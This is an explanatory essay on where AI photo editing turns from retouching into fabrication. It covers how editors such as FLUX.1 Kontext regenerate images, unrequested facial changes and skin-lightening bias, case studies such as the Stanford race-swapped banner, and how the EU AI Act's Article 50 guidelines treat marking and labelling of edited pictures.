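# Where Photo Editing Ends and Fabrication Begins for AI Image Tools

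## How AI editors change a photograph of a person

An AI photo editor takes a photograph and a typed request, such as "brighten her face" or "remove the man on the left", and returns a changed picture, usually within seconds. In *Photographers have always 'altered' reality, but now we can invent it*, the photography journalist Rod Lawton points out that a proficient Photoshop user could already swap a sky or clone out an object, and that AI mostly made it easy. The one new thing he sees is that generative AI can add people and objects that never existed, while older montage took its parts from other photographs.

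Retouching, for example evening out the light on a portrait, changes how a photograph looks without changing what a viewer would reasonably believe about the people or events in it. A material alteration, for example taking one person out of a picture of two people shaking hands, does change what a viewer would reasonably believe about them. Telling which kind of edit was made requires comparing the result with the original, meaning the photograph as the camera first captured it or as the user uploaded it.

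### What a phone does before anyone edits

A photograph is already heavily processed before an AI tool edits it. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Google and York University, describes the steps. A camera sensor is a grid of light detectors, each behind a red, green or blue filter, so each pixel records only one colour. Software estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. As the survey notes, two thirds of the colour values in a finished photograph are therefore estimates.

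The software also fills in dead pixels from their neighbours and corrects the fall-off of light towards the corners. It divides each colour channel by an estimate of the light's colour, so that white paper looks white under a yellow lamp (white balance). It compresses the sensor's 1,024 to 16,384 brightness levels into the 256 or 1,024 of the finished file (tone mapping), and it smooths away random speckle. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) lists much the same steps but puts the smoothing earlier. According to Delbracio and colleagues, manufacturers also have "golden eye" experts tune the colours to taste, sometimes treating skin tones separately, and cameras sold in Asia and South America often have a more vivid look than those sold in Europe and North America.

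Most phones also take several frames for each photograph and merge them. Google's HDR+ method aligns and blends two to eight frames, starting from one taken close to when the user pressed the button. Some cameras can save a "raw" file instead, but it records only one colour per pixel, and software has to process it before it looks like a photograph.

All of that processing uses light that the sensor measured, either a few pixels away or a fraction of a second apart. Newer phones may add detail that the sensor never recorded. Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues at Samsung and the University of Toronto warn in *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) that camera makers are starting to build generative models into the processing itself. In one of their examples, AI zoom turned the R and M on a number plate into A and N, and made an 8 look like a B. In another, a face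 came out with a different gaze, mouth and teeth. They consider most invented content benign, such as crisper edges and texture, but expect the risk to grow with the zoom factor. Their examples don't show how often phones on sale make such changes.

Even without this newer technology, phones have beautified users who didn't ask for it. In 2018, Smart HDR on new iPhones automatically smoothed users' skin, according to the University of Sydney's *YouTube's AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated*. Apple later called this a bug and reversed it.

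A rule that forbids "processing" would forbid every digital photograph. As Lawton says, even a picture straight from the camera reflects where the photographer stood, how they framed the scene and when they pressed the shutter. A usable rule has to be based on what an edit does to the original, whatever imperfections the original already has.

### Three kinds of edit

**Adjusting recorded pixels** means computing every pixel of the result from pixels of the original by an explicit rule. Raising the brightness by a quarter, for example, turns every value of 80 into 100. Contrast and colour balance work similarly, and a crop discards the pixels outside a rectangle. These edits add nothing that the camera did not supply, but they can still mislead, since a crop can remove a person and a dark enough shadow can hide a bruise.

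**Inpainting.** Here a model produces new pixels inside a selected area, the mask, and the software keeps the rest. Suppose someone wants a bystander gone:

1. The user paints over the bystander, or the software finds the outline itself. That area becomes the mask.
2. The model receives the surrounding picture, the mask and often a line of text.
3. It fills the mask with content that fits the surroundings, drawing on patterns learned from a large number of other images. The wall behind the bystander is an invention, because the camera never recorded that part of the wall.
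4. The software joins the new patch to the old picture and blends the seam.

A face outside the mask should stay unchanged if the program pastes the original pixels back. Some programs run the whole picture through the model and skip that last step, so everything changes slightly.

**Regenerating the whole picture.** Many editors that work from a typed request produce an entirely new image and use the photograph as a guide. A well-documented example is FLUX.1 Kontext, from the company Black Forest Labs. As Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, describe it, the process runs roughly like this:

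1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a compact set of numbers and can expand it again, turns the photograph into a sequence of tokens.
2. The software sets up a second sequence for the picture to come, and fills it with random noise.
3. The main network receives the noise, the photograph's tokens and the text request together, and estimates which way to shift the noise to bring it nearer to a finished picture.
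4. The software makes the shift and repeats. Ordinary sampling takes 50 to 250 passes through the network; extra training brings that number down.
5. The autoencoder expands the finished tokens into pixels.

Developers train the network by blending an example of a correct result, x, with noise, ε, to get z = (1 − t)x + tε, where t runs from 0 (the clean picture) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives z, t, the starting photograph and the instruction, and is penalized by the squared distance between its output and ε − x, the direction from the picture to the noise. When someone uses the editor, the software starts with pure noise and follows the direction the network predicts backwards to a picture.

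The software uses the photograph only as context in this procedure. It copies no pixels from the photograph into the result, so a face stays the same only to the extent that the network has learned to reproduce it. Editors inside chat assistants may instead produce the image piece by piece, but the result is still a new picture.

The wording of a request doesn't indicate whether the model will change only part of a photograph or regenerate all of it. One demonstration of FLUX.1 Kontext uses the request "remove the thing from her face", which sounds like a small local repair, but the model regenerates the whole image.

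### Why a face changes when nobody asked

Compression alone causes some loss. Batifol and colleagues ran 4,096 images through several autoencoders without editing them and measured how far the output differed from the input. Their own autoencoder did best, at 31.1 decibels on a standard scale of fidelity, which means a typical error of about 7 brightness levels out of 255 at each pixel. The weakest had about twice that error. Nobody would notice errors of this size in a sky, but they may be enough to shift an eyelid on a face a few dozen pixels wide.

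The generation step is probably the larger cause. The training penalty adds up errors across the whole picture, so a face that fills two per cent of the frame accounts for roughly two per cent of the penalty, even though viewers care about it most. Where the photograph and the request leave a detail open, the model's output tends towards what was common in its training images. In 2025, Batifol and colleagues reported that their model was better than its rivals at keeping a character's appearance accurate over several edits, but they still listed this as an open problem.

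In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured the direction of unrequested changes to faces. They gave 84 portraits, balanced by race, gender and age, to three openly available editors with 20 requests each, for 5,040 results. The requests concerned jobs ("depict the person as a cleaner") and situations such as illness or using a wheelchair. None involved changing skin colour. Depending on the editor, 62 to 71 per cent of the results had lighter skin than the original. The figure was 72 to 75 per cent for Indian and Black faces and 44 per cent for White faces.

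I would not carry those percentages over to ordinary retouching.

Seo and colleagues chose requests that would stress the editors, and they present their results as a diagnosis of the fault rather than an estimate of how common it is. Two AI models scored the pictures. People who rated 500 of the same pictures saw only about a third as much lightening on average, though they also found that it differed by race. With the editor that drifted most, adding a written description of the person's features to the request sharply reduced unwanted changes of apparent race for Black and Indian faces but hardly reduced them for White faces. This supports the idea that the models fill in missing details with typical ones.

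In 2026, an AI platform altered magazine editor Mischa Anouk Smith's face during an everyday photo edit. Her Marie Claire UK article, *AI Edited My Face Without Asking. At First I Laughed It Off*, describes how she posed in a spotted outfit with one arm out as if holding a lead. Her partner uploaded the photograph and asked for a dalmatian. The platform added the dog, but it also gave Smith a beaming smile with straight white teeth, higher cheekbones, smoother skin and tidier eyebrows. Smith writes that the result "still looked like me", and her partner hadn't noticed the changes. She doesn't name the platform, so its method is a guess, but the changes are consistent with regenerating the whole picture. Inpainting only the dog would have left her face as it was.

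Rhiannon Morgan's case resembles Smith's, and may have a different cause. Morgan, who is 30 and from Bridgend in Wales, has epidermolytic ichthyosis, a rare genetic condition in which the skin grows too quickly and blisters easily. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) reports that her photograph appeared in a workplace newsletter with the skin smoothed and the redness and hard skin on her hands gone. Someone had reportedly used AI to rearrange the images, with no intention of changing how anyone looked. Canva, the design platform, said that it does not automatically retouch photos and was looking into what had happened. Nobody has established the cause. (BBC Wales separately tested five AI tools, but with an explicit instruction to make people "normal", so those changes were requested.)

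### Why enlarging a blurred face invents one

*The face AI couldn't bring back* (Move the Needle, 2026) describes the writer's attempts to improve a photograph of eight women, probably taken in the late 1920s. One of them is the writer's grandmother, whose face is tiny and vague but recognisable. The writer first tried improving the picture by hand, then tried AI and professional photo services. The AI version appeared to show more detail, but the woman in it was no longer recognisable as the writer's grandmother.

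Enlarging a picture four times in each direction replaces every pixel with sixteen. A very large number of different sharp faces would shrink down to the same small blur. For example, one could have a slightly open mouth and another closed lips. The small picture no longer contains the information that distinguished them.

When many faces could fit the same photograph, the software's output depends on how its model was trained. A model rewarded only for closeness to the true pixels does best by outputting something like the average of all the possible faces, which is blurry. Masud and colleagues note that developers therefore moved towards training that rewards a realistic look. Models trained that way output one sharp, plausible face, but its sharpness is not evidence that it is the right one.

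Merging several frames from a burst or scanning a print again can make a picture clearer by adding real information. Each frame in a burst recorded its own light. A poor copy may be hiding detail that the source still has, so Move the Needle advises going back to the negative or the print before trying any enhancement. Other photographs of the same person can narrow the range of possible faces, though they don't guarantee a likeness. They also let someone check the result. The writer knew the grandmother's face from other pictures and could reject the edited version, but a person who had never seen her might have accepted it.

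### Sorting the edits, and what a tool can do about them

The definitions of retouching and material alteration don't correspond to the three kinds of edit. Inpainting a speck of dust on an old print is retouching, even though the pixels are new. Smoothing skin and reducing redness are very common forms of retouching, but in Morgan's photograph they removed a visible difference, the usual term for a scar, birthmark, skin condition or other feature that makes someone's appearance unusual. A colleague who had never met her would have believed something false about her, so the edit was a material alteration. The grandmother's new face is also a material alteration if someone puts it in the family album as hers.

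The edits to Smith's picture are more mixed. Her partner asked for the dalmatian, which changes what a viewer would believe about the afternoon, but nobody asked for the smile, which changes what they would believe about her mood. The tidier eyebrows alone would probably pass as retouching. Whether someone requested a change is a separate question from whether the change is material, and a tool can get either one wrong.

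Faced with a request, a tool has five responses open to it:

- **Edit silently.** It returns the picture and attaches nothing. For a brighter exposure this is what most people would expect.
- **Edit and mark.** It adds a mark, a machine-readable sign in the file that AI made or altered the picture, such as signed metadata or a watermark. Software can find it; a person looking at the picture generally can't.
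- **Edit and label.** The picture carries a notice that a viewer can see without any tool. A label can go together with a mark.
- **Ask a question.** Before editing, the tool checks what the user wants, for instance whether "clean up my skin" includes the scar. This costs the user a little time on every request where the answer was obvious.
- **Refuse.** It makes no edit.

A tool that chooses among these based only on the typed request would have handled Smith's photograph badly, whatever its rule about faces, because the request mentioned only a dog. To catch the new smile, the tool would have had to compare the edited picture with the original before returning it.

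## Deciding what the line is meant to protect

Comparing an edited photograph with its original shows what changed, but it doesn't show which changes matter. That depends on what the line is for. Someone who worries about synthetic imagery in general will draw it in a different place from someone who worries about misled readers, or about the people in the picture. There are four candidate tests:

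- **Process:** did anyone use generative AI on the picture?
- **Content:** did the people, objects or actions shown change?
- **Effect:** would a viewer come to believe something false?
- **The person depicted:** did they consent, and does the edit demean or erase them?

The definition of a material alteration depends on what a viewer would reasonably believe, so it is already an effect test. There are also serious arguments for the other three tests, and many real policies use one of them instead.

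### Was generative AI used?

The process test depends only on whether a generative model produced some of the pixels, so nobody has to guess how a viewer will react. In *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, an MIT policy brief, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2023) give this as one reason to base labels on process. They add that attitudes to fact-checkers are highly polarised, so people may accept a neutral statement about AI more readily than a verdict about truth. Knowing where a picture came from may also have some value in itself.

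The test also catches inventions that look like technical clean-up. In January 2026, an AI-enhanced still from blurry bystander video of a shooting in Minneapolis circulated widely. The documentary columnists anlen and Cizek write in *AI Enhancement Isn’t Assistance—It’s Reconstruction, And That Changes Everything* that some viewers mistook the phone in Alex Pretti's hand for a gun. Whoever sharpened the frame might honestly have said they had improved its quality. A rule based on the use of AI would have flagged the image anyway.

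But the same rule also flags much that is harmless. The MIT brief separates the process-based goal of telling viewers how a picture was made from the impact-based goal of making it less likely to mislead them. Using an algorithm to remove strangers from the background of a family photo involves AI but is harmless, while a genuine photograph with a false caption can mislead viewers without any AI.

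The process test also misses fabrications made by other means. More than 20 years ago, before today's generative editors existed, the University of Wisconsin–Madison apologised for digitally adding a Black student's face to a photograph of a football crowd on the cover of an admissions brochure. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Race on Campus* describes that case and another from 2019, when a local television station reported that York College of Pennsylvania had edited two minority students into a billboard.

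Another difficulty is that a statement about process can affect whether viewers believe what an image shows. The MIT brief reports surveys in five countries in which people matched the term "AI-generated" with AI-made content, whether or not it was misleading, and "manipulated" with misleading content, however it was made. So the public can distinguish how content was made from whether it misleads. Yet people said that either kind of label would make them less confident that the events shown had happened.

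*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this on 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had found to be AI-generated and misleading. Some saw the post without a label, and the rest saw it with one of several labels underneath. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. The "manipulated" label also made people less likely to say they would share the post, but the AI label had no detectable effect on this. In the second experiment, a label that combined AI origin with a warning that the image could mislead lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

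These effects are modest, and because every image was misleading, the experiments can't show how people would respond to the same label on an honest portrait with a tidier background. Other studies give some reason for concern. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that readers doubted headlines with an AI label even when the headlines were true or written by a human, because they assumed AI had done all the work. In an image study summarised in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with generated pictures, but made participants more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made ones. Participants also became more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled generated pictures.

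Germani (2026) argues in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* that such results are to be expected from a label that carries no information about truthfulness. The label may stigmatise legitimate uses and encourage misplaced trust in anything unmarked. Meta faced the problem of stigma when photographers who had only retouched their pictures objected to its "Made with AI" label. These problems are a good reason not to separate retouching from fabrication by how an image was made, but a much weaker reason not to record that process in the file.

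### Did the people, objects or actions change?

To apply the content test, a reviewer lists the people, objects and actions in the original picture and in the edited one. If the lists differ, the edit is over the line. The Wisconsin brochure fails immediately. The reviewer doesn't need to know which software produced the result or who will see it, and two reviewers working separately should usually agree.

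How much they agree depends on how detailed the list is. If it covers only who is present, what they hold and what they are doing, then slimming a waist or smoothing skin passes. The Minneapolis still could pass too, since it showed the same man with something in his hand before and after. If the list also covers body shape, skin and expression, then hiding a pimple in a passport-style work portrait fails, and so does most of what portrait studios have sold for a century.

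Even a sensible list gives false alarms because it treats every person and object alike. It counts removing the strangers from the family photo as a change of content, along with cloning out a paper cup.

Meta found a general definition hard to write because "even minor edits can significantly affect the content's meaning, depending on the context," according to a company paper that Paul Melcher quotes in an essay for Kaptur, a site about visual technology. A list of contents doesn't include that context.

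### Would a viewer believe something false?

Most people who object to a fabricated photograph object because it misleads somebody, and the effect test addresses that directly. It covers a misleading crop, even though cropping involves no AI and no new pixels. It also explains why the same edit can be acceptable in one picture and not in another. Removing a stranger from a beach photograph doesn't change what the family believes about their holiday, but removing a man from a photograph of a meeting he attended makes viewers think he wasn't there.

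Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* argues that labels should show whether a change matters to audiences, as well as describe the change technically. The EU AI Act's definition of a deep fake likewise depends partly on whether the image would falsely appear authentic or truthful.

The drawback of this definition is that someone has to predict what other people will believe. An editing tool usually receives a picture and a request, but no caption or indication of where the picture will go. A bruise painted onto a cheek could be make-up planning or false evidence. Viewers also differ in what they know, so an old friend will spot a false smile that a stranger accepts. The word "reasonably" in the definition is meant to exclude unusual viewers, but people will still disagree about what a reasonable viewer would think.

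The effect test also allows edits that are cruel but not deceptive. If someone edits a pig's snout onto a classmate's face and posts the picture, viewers will know the snout is fake. A prominent notice that AI made the edit would remove any remaining doubt, but it wouldn't make the picture less cruel to the classmate.

### What about the person in the picture?

Rhiannon Morgan's newsletter photograph, in which her skin condition disappeared, is the best example in favor of a test based on the person depicted. Colleagues who worked beside her knew what her hands looked like, so the picture can't have misled them about her skin. But it still presented her to her workplace without part of her appearance, and she couldn't have been asked about the change first because nobody intended it.

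Consent is a poor test of truth, though. A man who asks for a bruise to be added to a photo of his own face to support a false complaint has consented to the edit, but the picture is still a fabrication. Requiring consent for every edit would also forbid too much, since a photographer at a street festival can't find every passer-by to ask about brightening the exposure.

Whether an edit "erases" someone is no simpler to judge, because some people would like to be erased. A stranger in the background of someone else's holiday picture may prefer to be removed, and a parent may want a child's face blurred before a school posts a group photograph. Deciding which kind of removal it is requires knowing whether the person had a reason to be in the picture. Morgan did, as one of the newsletter's subjects, but the stranger did not.

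### Three cases from autumn 2026

Stanford's housing and dining department hung a banner showing three students in a dining hall. The original photo included Billy Ramirez, a Hispanic student, but the banner showed an AI-generated Black woman in his place. Molloy (2026) broke the story on 21 September in the student-run Stanford Review, in *Stanford R&DE Uses AI to Race Swap Students for Advertising*, and noted that the other two students looked thinner. The photo was taken at a 2024 Lunar New Year celebration, and the university had earlier used it unaltered, according to KQED's *Stanford AI Usage, ‘Face Swaps’ on Campus Banner Sparks National Backlash*.

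Stanford's own policy is a pure process rule that strictly prohibits using AI to produce or alter images of the university's people, events or facilities. ABC News' *Students outraged after Stanford University uses AI to alter race* (2026) quotes the university's statement, which confirmed that someone had used AI in breach of the policy and said the banners had come down. The rule made the case easy to settle within days, since nobody had to argue about what the banners meant. But it would also have forbidden using AI to remove a speck of dust from a professor's portrait, and its wording wouldn't have covered the same substitution done by hand.

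The result of an effect test depends heavily on which belief one checks. A defender of the banner could say that its general message was true, since Stanford does have Black students, but the banner was still false about the meal and the three people it showed. That false belief counts because a photograph of identifiable students is also a claim about those students.

Ramirez told the Review that he felt "silenced and erased", a complaint that doesn't depend on what viewers believed. Zachary Henderson, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, told ABC News that he didn't think Ramirez had any legal recourse, whereas the two students with altered faces and bodies might ask what they had consented to. Ramirez may therefore have the least legal protection of the three, although he was treated worst.

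In the same week, a picture that President Trump had posted on Truth Social of himself with China's president, Xi Jinping, came under scrutiny. *Trump Shares Doctored Photo That Appears to Replace Official With Natalie Harp* (2026), gen-ai.news' short summary of a PetaPixel story, reports that experts concluded someone had replaced an official in the original with Harp, a Trump aide. They pointed to inconsistent lighting, skin tone and edges around her figure. It remained unconfirmed whether the editor used generative AI or ordinary compositing software, so the process test can't settle the case. If the experts are right, the picture is clearly a fabrication under the content and effect tests. Consent from Harp and the missing official wouldn't change that, because viewers would still have a false idea of who stood beside the two presidents.

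*Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes accounts on X that alter real photographs of celebrities and invent stories to go with them. One account made the singer Miley Cyrus look unhealthily thin and blamed a divorce. A week later, it made her look several sizes larger by putting her face on a picture of the actress Lena Dunham, and asked, "How did her body change this fast?" Another account replaced the water bottle in Billie Eilish's hand with a cigarette. Harrison Dupré says the pictures are persuasive because so much of each original remains intact. This is a reason not to measure materiality by the share of pixels that changed.

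In the table, "yes" means that the edit is over the line under that test.

| Edit | Process | Content | Effect | Person depicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford: one student replaced | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stanford: two students made thinner | Yes | Only if body shape is on the list | Yes, though about a smaller matter | Yes, unless they agreed |
| Trump–Xi: official apparently replaced | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
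| Cyrus made thinner, with a story about a divorce | Yes | Only if body shape is on the list | Yes | Yes |
| Strangers removed from a family photo | Yes, if AI did it | Yes | No | Probably not |

The effect test handles these five best, which is a reason to keep it as the definition of a material alteration. Comparing the contents of the two pictures is the most practical way to gather evidence for it. The person depicted needs a separate rule, because a demeaning picture is still unacceptable when it carries a truthful notice, and the person's consent doesn't make a false picture true.

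### May owners make a picture match their memory?

People disagree most about edits to private photographs. A mother has a picture of her two children in a garden. One is blinking, and there is a bin behind them, but she remembers only two happy children in a garden. If she opens the child's eyes and removes the bin, and the picture never leaves her phone, it is hard to name anyone she has deceived.

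Phone makers gave different answers in interviews during 2024. Early that year, Patrick Chomet of Samsung told TechRadar that there was no such thing as a real picture because sensors and software contribute so much. Isaac Reynolds, who worked on Google's Pixel camera, told Wired in August that an edit could recreate a moment as its owner remembers it, even if the result wasn't faithful to a particular millisecond. In September, Jon McCormack of Apple's camera software team described a photograph to The Verge as a celebration of something that really happened. Apple was also adding an object remover. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, told the Wall Street Journal in October that the company had debated the feature and accepted it for stray details that don't fundamentally change the meaning of what happened. These remarks are two years old and may not reflect the companies' current positions.

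Brightening a face is different from inventing a smile, even though Chomet was right that every digital photograph is processed. Federighi's position is close to an effect test. Reynolds's is the most interesting because it judges the picture against the owner's memory. That standard works only if the memory stays the same when the picture changes.

Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, ran an experiment that bears on this. They recruited 200 people in the United States and divided them into four groups of 50. Everyone looked through 24 photographs for two minutes and then played Pac-Man for two minutes. Next they saw a second set, which differed by group:

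1. the same photographs again (the control group);
2. the photographs with 12 of the 24 altered in Photoshop's AI tools;
3. short AI-generated videos made from the unaltered photographs;
4. short AI-generated videos made from the altered set.

The alterations included changing an expression, changing a runner's ethnicity and adding a military vehicle. Every group's second set was labeled as enhanced. Participants then answered one question about each original picture, such as whether the bride had been smiling, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

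The control group gave wrong answers to 19 per cent of the questions about the 12 pictures that the researchers had altered for the other groups. People who had seen the altered stills got 31 per cent wrong, or 1.67 times as many, and those who had seen videos of the altered pictures got 39 per cent wrong, about twice the control group's rate. Average confidence in the wrong answers rose from 4.5 in the control group to 5.0 with altered stills and 5.4 with videos, though only the videos differed significantly from the control. On the 12 pictures that the researchers had left unaltered, the groups did not differ significantly.

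Among the still images, wrong answers rose most for edits to people, from 19 to 42 per cent. They rose from 10 to 25 per cent for surroundings and from 16 to 21 per cent for objects. Pataranutaporn and colleagues present this breakdown as exploratory, and each category contained only a few pictures.

The result is strong evidence that an edited picture can displace someone's memory of what they saw a few minutes earlier. It is weaker evidence about family albums, because participants had looked at each stranger's photograph for only about five seconds, which isn't much like attending a wedding. The control group also saw the originals twice, so some of its advantage may come from practice. Some people may have answered from the picture they had seen last, without forming a lasting false memory. The label didn't prevent the errors, but we can't tell how much it helped because every group saw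 it.

The participants also didn't edit their own pictures. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that people who do will eventually forget the edit and end up in much the same position as the participants, but they leave that for later research. They also see possible benefits, such as softening a picture of a painful memory to help someone cope with it. Someone who chooses to do that knows the edit is meant to affect their memory, while the mother in the garden may not expect her edit to affect hers at all.

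Her freedom to edit the picture seems right while it stays private, but she and her children will be looking at it in twenty years, and the children may have no other memory of the day. In one scenario the researchers describe, an automatic filter removes bystanders without keeping the original, and the owner later gives mistaken evidence about a crime. Saving the original alongside the edited version would let the owner make the edit and still check what the camera recorded.

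## The EU's line between standard editing, marked content and deep fakes

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets two separate thresholds for edited pictures, one for marking the file and one for disclosing the edit. A parent in the EU who edits a private photograph to open a blinking child's eyes doesn't have to tell anyone, but the company that supplies the editing tool may still have to mark the file.

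Article 50(2) requires the provider, the company that supplies the tool, to mark the output and make sure people have a way to detect the mark. Exceptions cover tools that only assist with standard editing, tools that don't substantially alter the input or its meaning, and uses that the law authorises for fighting crime. Article 50(4) requires deployers, the people or organisations that use the tool professionally, to label any deep fakes they make. The provider's mark doesn't count as this label.

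Neither rule forbids any edits, but labelling an unlawful picture doesn't make it lawful. Other laws still apply, such as the EU's ban on tools that undress people in photographs.

The Act's wording is brief, and most of the practical detail is in the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), a set of guidelines published on 20 July. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's briefing *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026), national authorities will use the guidelines as their main reference.

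### When a tool must mark the picture

Under paragraph 90 of the guidelines, standard editing means preparing existing content for publication or distribution, and it "does not involve generating new content". An edit is no longer standard if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". Paragraph 91 covers tools that don't substantially alter the input, and there the European Commission asks for a case-by-case judgment based on the format, the type of media and any changes that affect meaning, style or intent.

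Paragraph 92 applies the exemption to each result separately. If someone uses the same tool to remove red-eye from one picture and add a person to another, the tool's provider has to mark only the second.

This matters for editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext, which regenerate the whole picture even to remove red-eye. "New content" probably means a new thing in the scene rather than just new pixels, because the Commission also exempts pixel filling that adapts a picture to a new shape, which can add a strip of scene that the camera never recorded. A stricter reading would deny these editors the exemption. But if the model also raised the person's cheekbones, the provider couldn't defend itself by saying that the user had asked only about the eyes.

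The table sorts the Commission's main photographic examples and shows how the Commission treats them in its May 2026 consultation draft.

| Edit | May draft | July guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Removing red-eye caused by flash | Exempt | Exempt |
| Removing dust spots caused by a dirty lens or sensor | Exempt | Exempt |
| Minor cropping, minor colour correction, levelling the horizon | Exempt | Exempt |
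| Lightening, darkening or sharpening | Exempt if limited | Exempt |
| Pixelating or blurring faces | Mark | Exempt |
| Deleting or obscuring the background | Mark | Exempt |
| Colourising a black-and-white picture | Mark | Exempt |
| Filling in pixels for a new aspect ratio or more clarity | Not listed | Exempt |
| Adding or removing an object | Mark | Mark if it changes meaning and substance |
| Adding, removing or replacing a person | Not listed by name | Mark if it changes meaning and substance |
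| Extreme changes to light, colour or contrast | Mark | Mark if they change meaning, intent and messaging |
| Making a composite | Mark | Mark if it changes how people, objects, events or facts appear |
| Replacing a face or substantially modifying it | Not listed | Mark |
| Changing body shape or skin colour | Mark | Mark |

### What changed between May and July

In the draft, the European Commission (2026) had listed colourising, face blurring and background removal among the edits that change meaning and so need a mark. The law firm Covington (2026) correctly reported this for colourising in its summary of the draft, but anyone who still relies on a summary from that time will be wrong about which edits need a mark.

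Both versions give the same general definition of standard editing, which puts the limit at material changes that affect "meaning, style or intent". Yet the Commission required a mark on a colourised photograph in May and exempted it in July, so the definition alone can't settle a hard case. "Style" is especially unhelpful, because turning a colour portrait black and white changes its style, and the July guidelines exempt that too. It is also unclear whether the intent that counts is the photographer's, the editor's or the publisher's.

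Most of the entries that require a mark now carry a condition. In May, adding or deleting any object required a mark, but as of July it requires one only if it changes the meaning and substance of the picture. This replaces a content test with something close to an effect test, so a provider no longer has to mark a beach photograph just because a family removed a stranger's umbrella.

The drawback is that the provider has to judge whether an edit changes a picture's meaning, usually without knowing the caption or where the picture will appear. A cautious provider will probably mark every generative edit, even if some don't need it. Since Article 50(2) doesn't require a record of a picture's history, a picture with an umbrella removed could then carry the same mark as one with a new face.

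Some of the exempt edits also overlap with edits that need a mark. Colourising a photo is exempt, but changing someone's skin colour isn't. A black-and-white portrait records how light the skin looked but not its hue, so a colourising model has to choose the hue. The AI image editors that Seo and colleagues tested often lightened skin without being asked. A colouriser that did the same could give the person in the portrait the wrong skin colour, and comparing the result with the original wouldn't reliably reveal the mistake.

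Sharpening raises a similar problem. The Commission exempts sharpening and pixel filling "for enhanced clarity", and people wanted just that from the blurry Minneapolis video frame and the photograph of the grandmother. Yet the grandmother's new face must be a substantial facial modification, whatever the software calls the feature. The sensible reading is that edits on the list are exempt by default but lose the exemption when they materially change what the picture means. Paragraph 90 supports this reading, though the Court of Justice could disagree.

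### When a professional must label a deep fake

The Act's definition of a deep fake covers image, audio and video content that AI generated or manipulated. Paragraph 113 of the guidelines divides the rest of the definition into four conditions, all of which a picture has to meet:

1. It closely resembles its subject. The match needn't be exact, and distinctive features carry weight in the comparison.
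2. The subject exists, could plausibly exist or could plausibly have existed. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower fails this condition, but a realistic stranger whom the model invented meets it.
3. The subject is a person, object, place, entity or event. "Entity" here means an animal or another living thing, and "person" includes someone's expressions and behaviour.
4. The picture would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful.

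An edited photograph of a real person nearly always meets the first three conditions, because it began as a picture of that person. Disputes will be about whether the image would falsely appear authentic or truthful.

The European Commission distinguishes authenticity from truthfulness. A picture is authentic if it is what it appears to be, for example if the people in it were there and behaved as shown. It is truthful if what it represents is factually correct. Falsely appearing to be either one is enough to meet this part of the deep fake definition. The Stanford banner would therefore fail on authenticity, even if its general message about the student body was true.

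A picture can be a deep fake even if nobody intended to deceive. Paragraph 114 calls for an objective assessment of the picture as a whole, including its message, the setting in which people will see it and what they expect there. If AI accidentally smoothed Rhiannon Morgan's skin in her workplace newsletter, the picture could have counted as a deep fake in the EU. Her employer would then have had to label it, because the Commission doesn't count employees who follow instructions as separate deployers.

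Under paragraph 115, a deployer has to consider everyone it can reasonably expect to see the picture, including children, older people and others who know little about AI, not just an average or reasonable viewer. The picture may count as a deep fake even if it would mislead only one of these groups. The expected audience for a company newsletter is normally the staff, which would include a new recruit who had never met Morgan. The deployer doesn't have to plan for someone passing the picture on to the public.

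An altered picture may not count as a deep fake if its audience doesn't expect it to be authentic or truthful. The Commission's examples come from film production, such as special effects and background scenes. Nothing in the guidelines supports extending this to fashion photography on the grounds that readers expect models to be slimmed. That would relax deployers' duty to label pictures wherever misleading edits had become common enough.

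When a deep fake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, deployers still have to disclose it, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A satirical picture of a politician can qualify for this lighter duty. If a picture is both creative and informative, the ordinary duty to label applies, so a news magazine can't avoid the label by calling an altered portrait an illustration.

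### Passers-by and cosmetic adjustments

Paragraph 116 covers edits too small to make a picture a deep fake. The Commission's examples include removing a passer-by, correcting colour, and "cosmetic adjustments and enhancements". Whether an edit counts as this minor depends on the context and on its effect on viewers. The Commission's contrasting example is substantial AI editing of the background in a journalistic image that goes beyond standard editorial practice.

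Calling someone a passer-by, as in the first example, already assumes that he doesn't matter. That assumption holds for a man crossing the street behind a bride, but the same man behind a government minister may be a lobbyist whom the minister denies having met, and the person editing the photograph may not recognise him. In a picture of a demonstration, every stranger is evidence of how many people came.

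An edit can also be exempt from marking and still produce a deep fake. Deleting a background, for example, is unconditionally exempt from marking. But a newspaper that uses AI to delete the background of a news photograph may have made a deep fake, in which case its readers would see a label on a picture whose file contains no mark.

Cosmetic adjustments have no stated upper limit. The rule on marks is more specific, because it requires providers to mark changes to body shape or skin colour and any substantial modification of a face. For labels, the closest thing to a limit is in paragraph 114, where the Commission includes the de-ageing of film actors among manipulations likely to mislead an audience. Taking twenty years off a face would therefore probably count as misleading, while softening a shadow under one eye probably wouldn't. Most commercial portrait retouching falls between these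 two examples.

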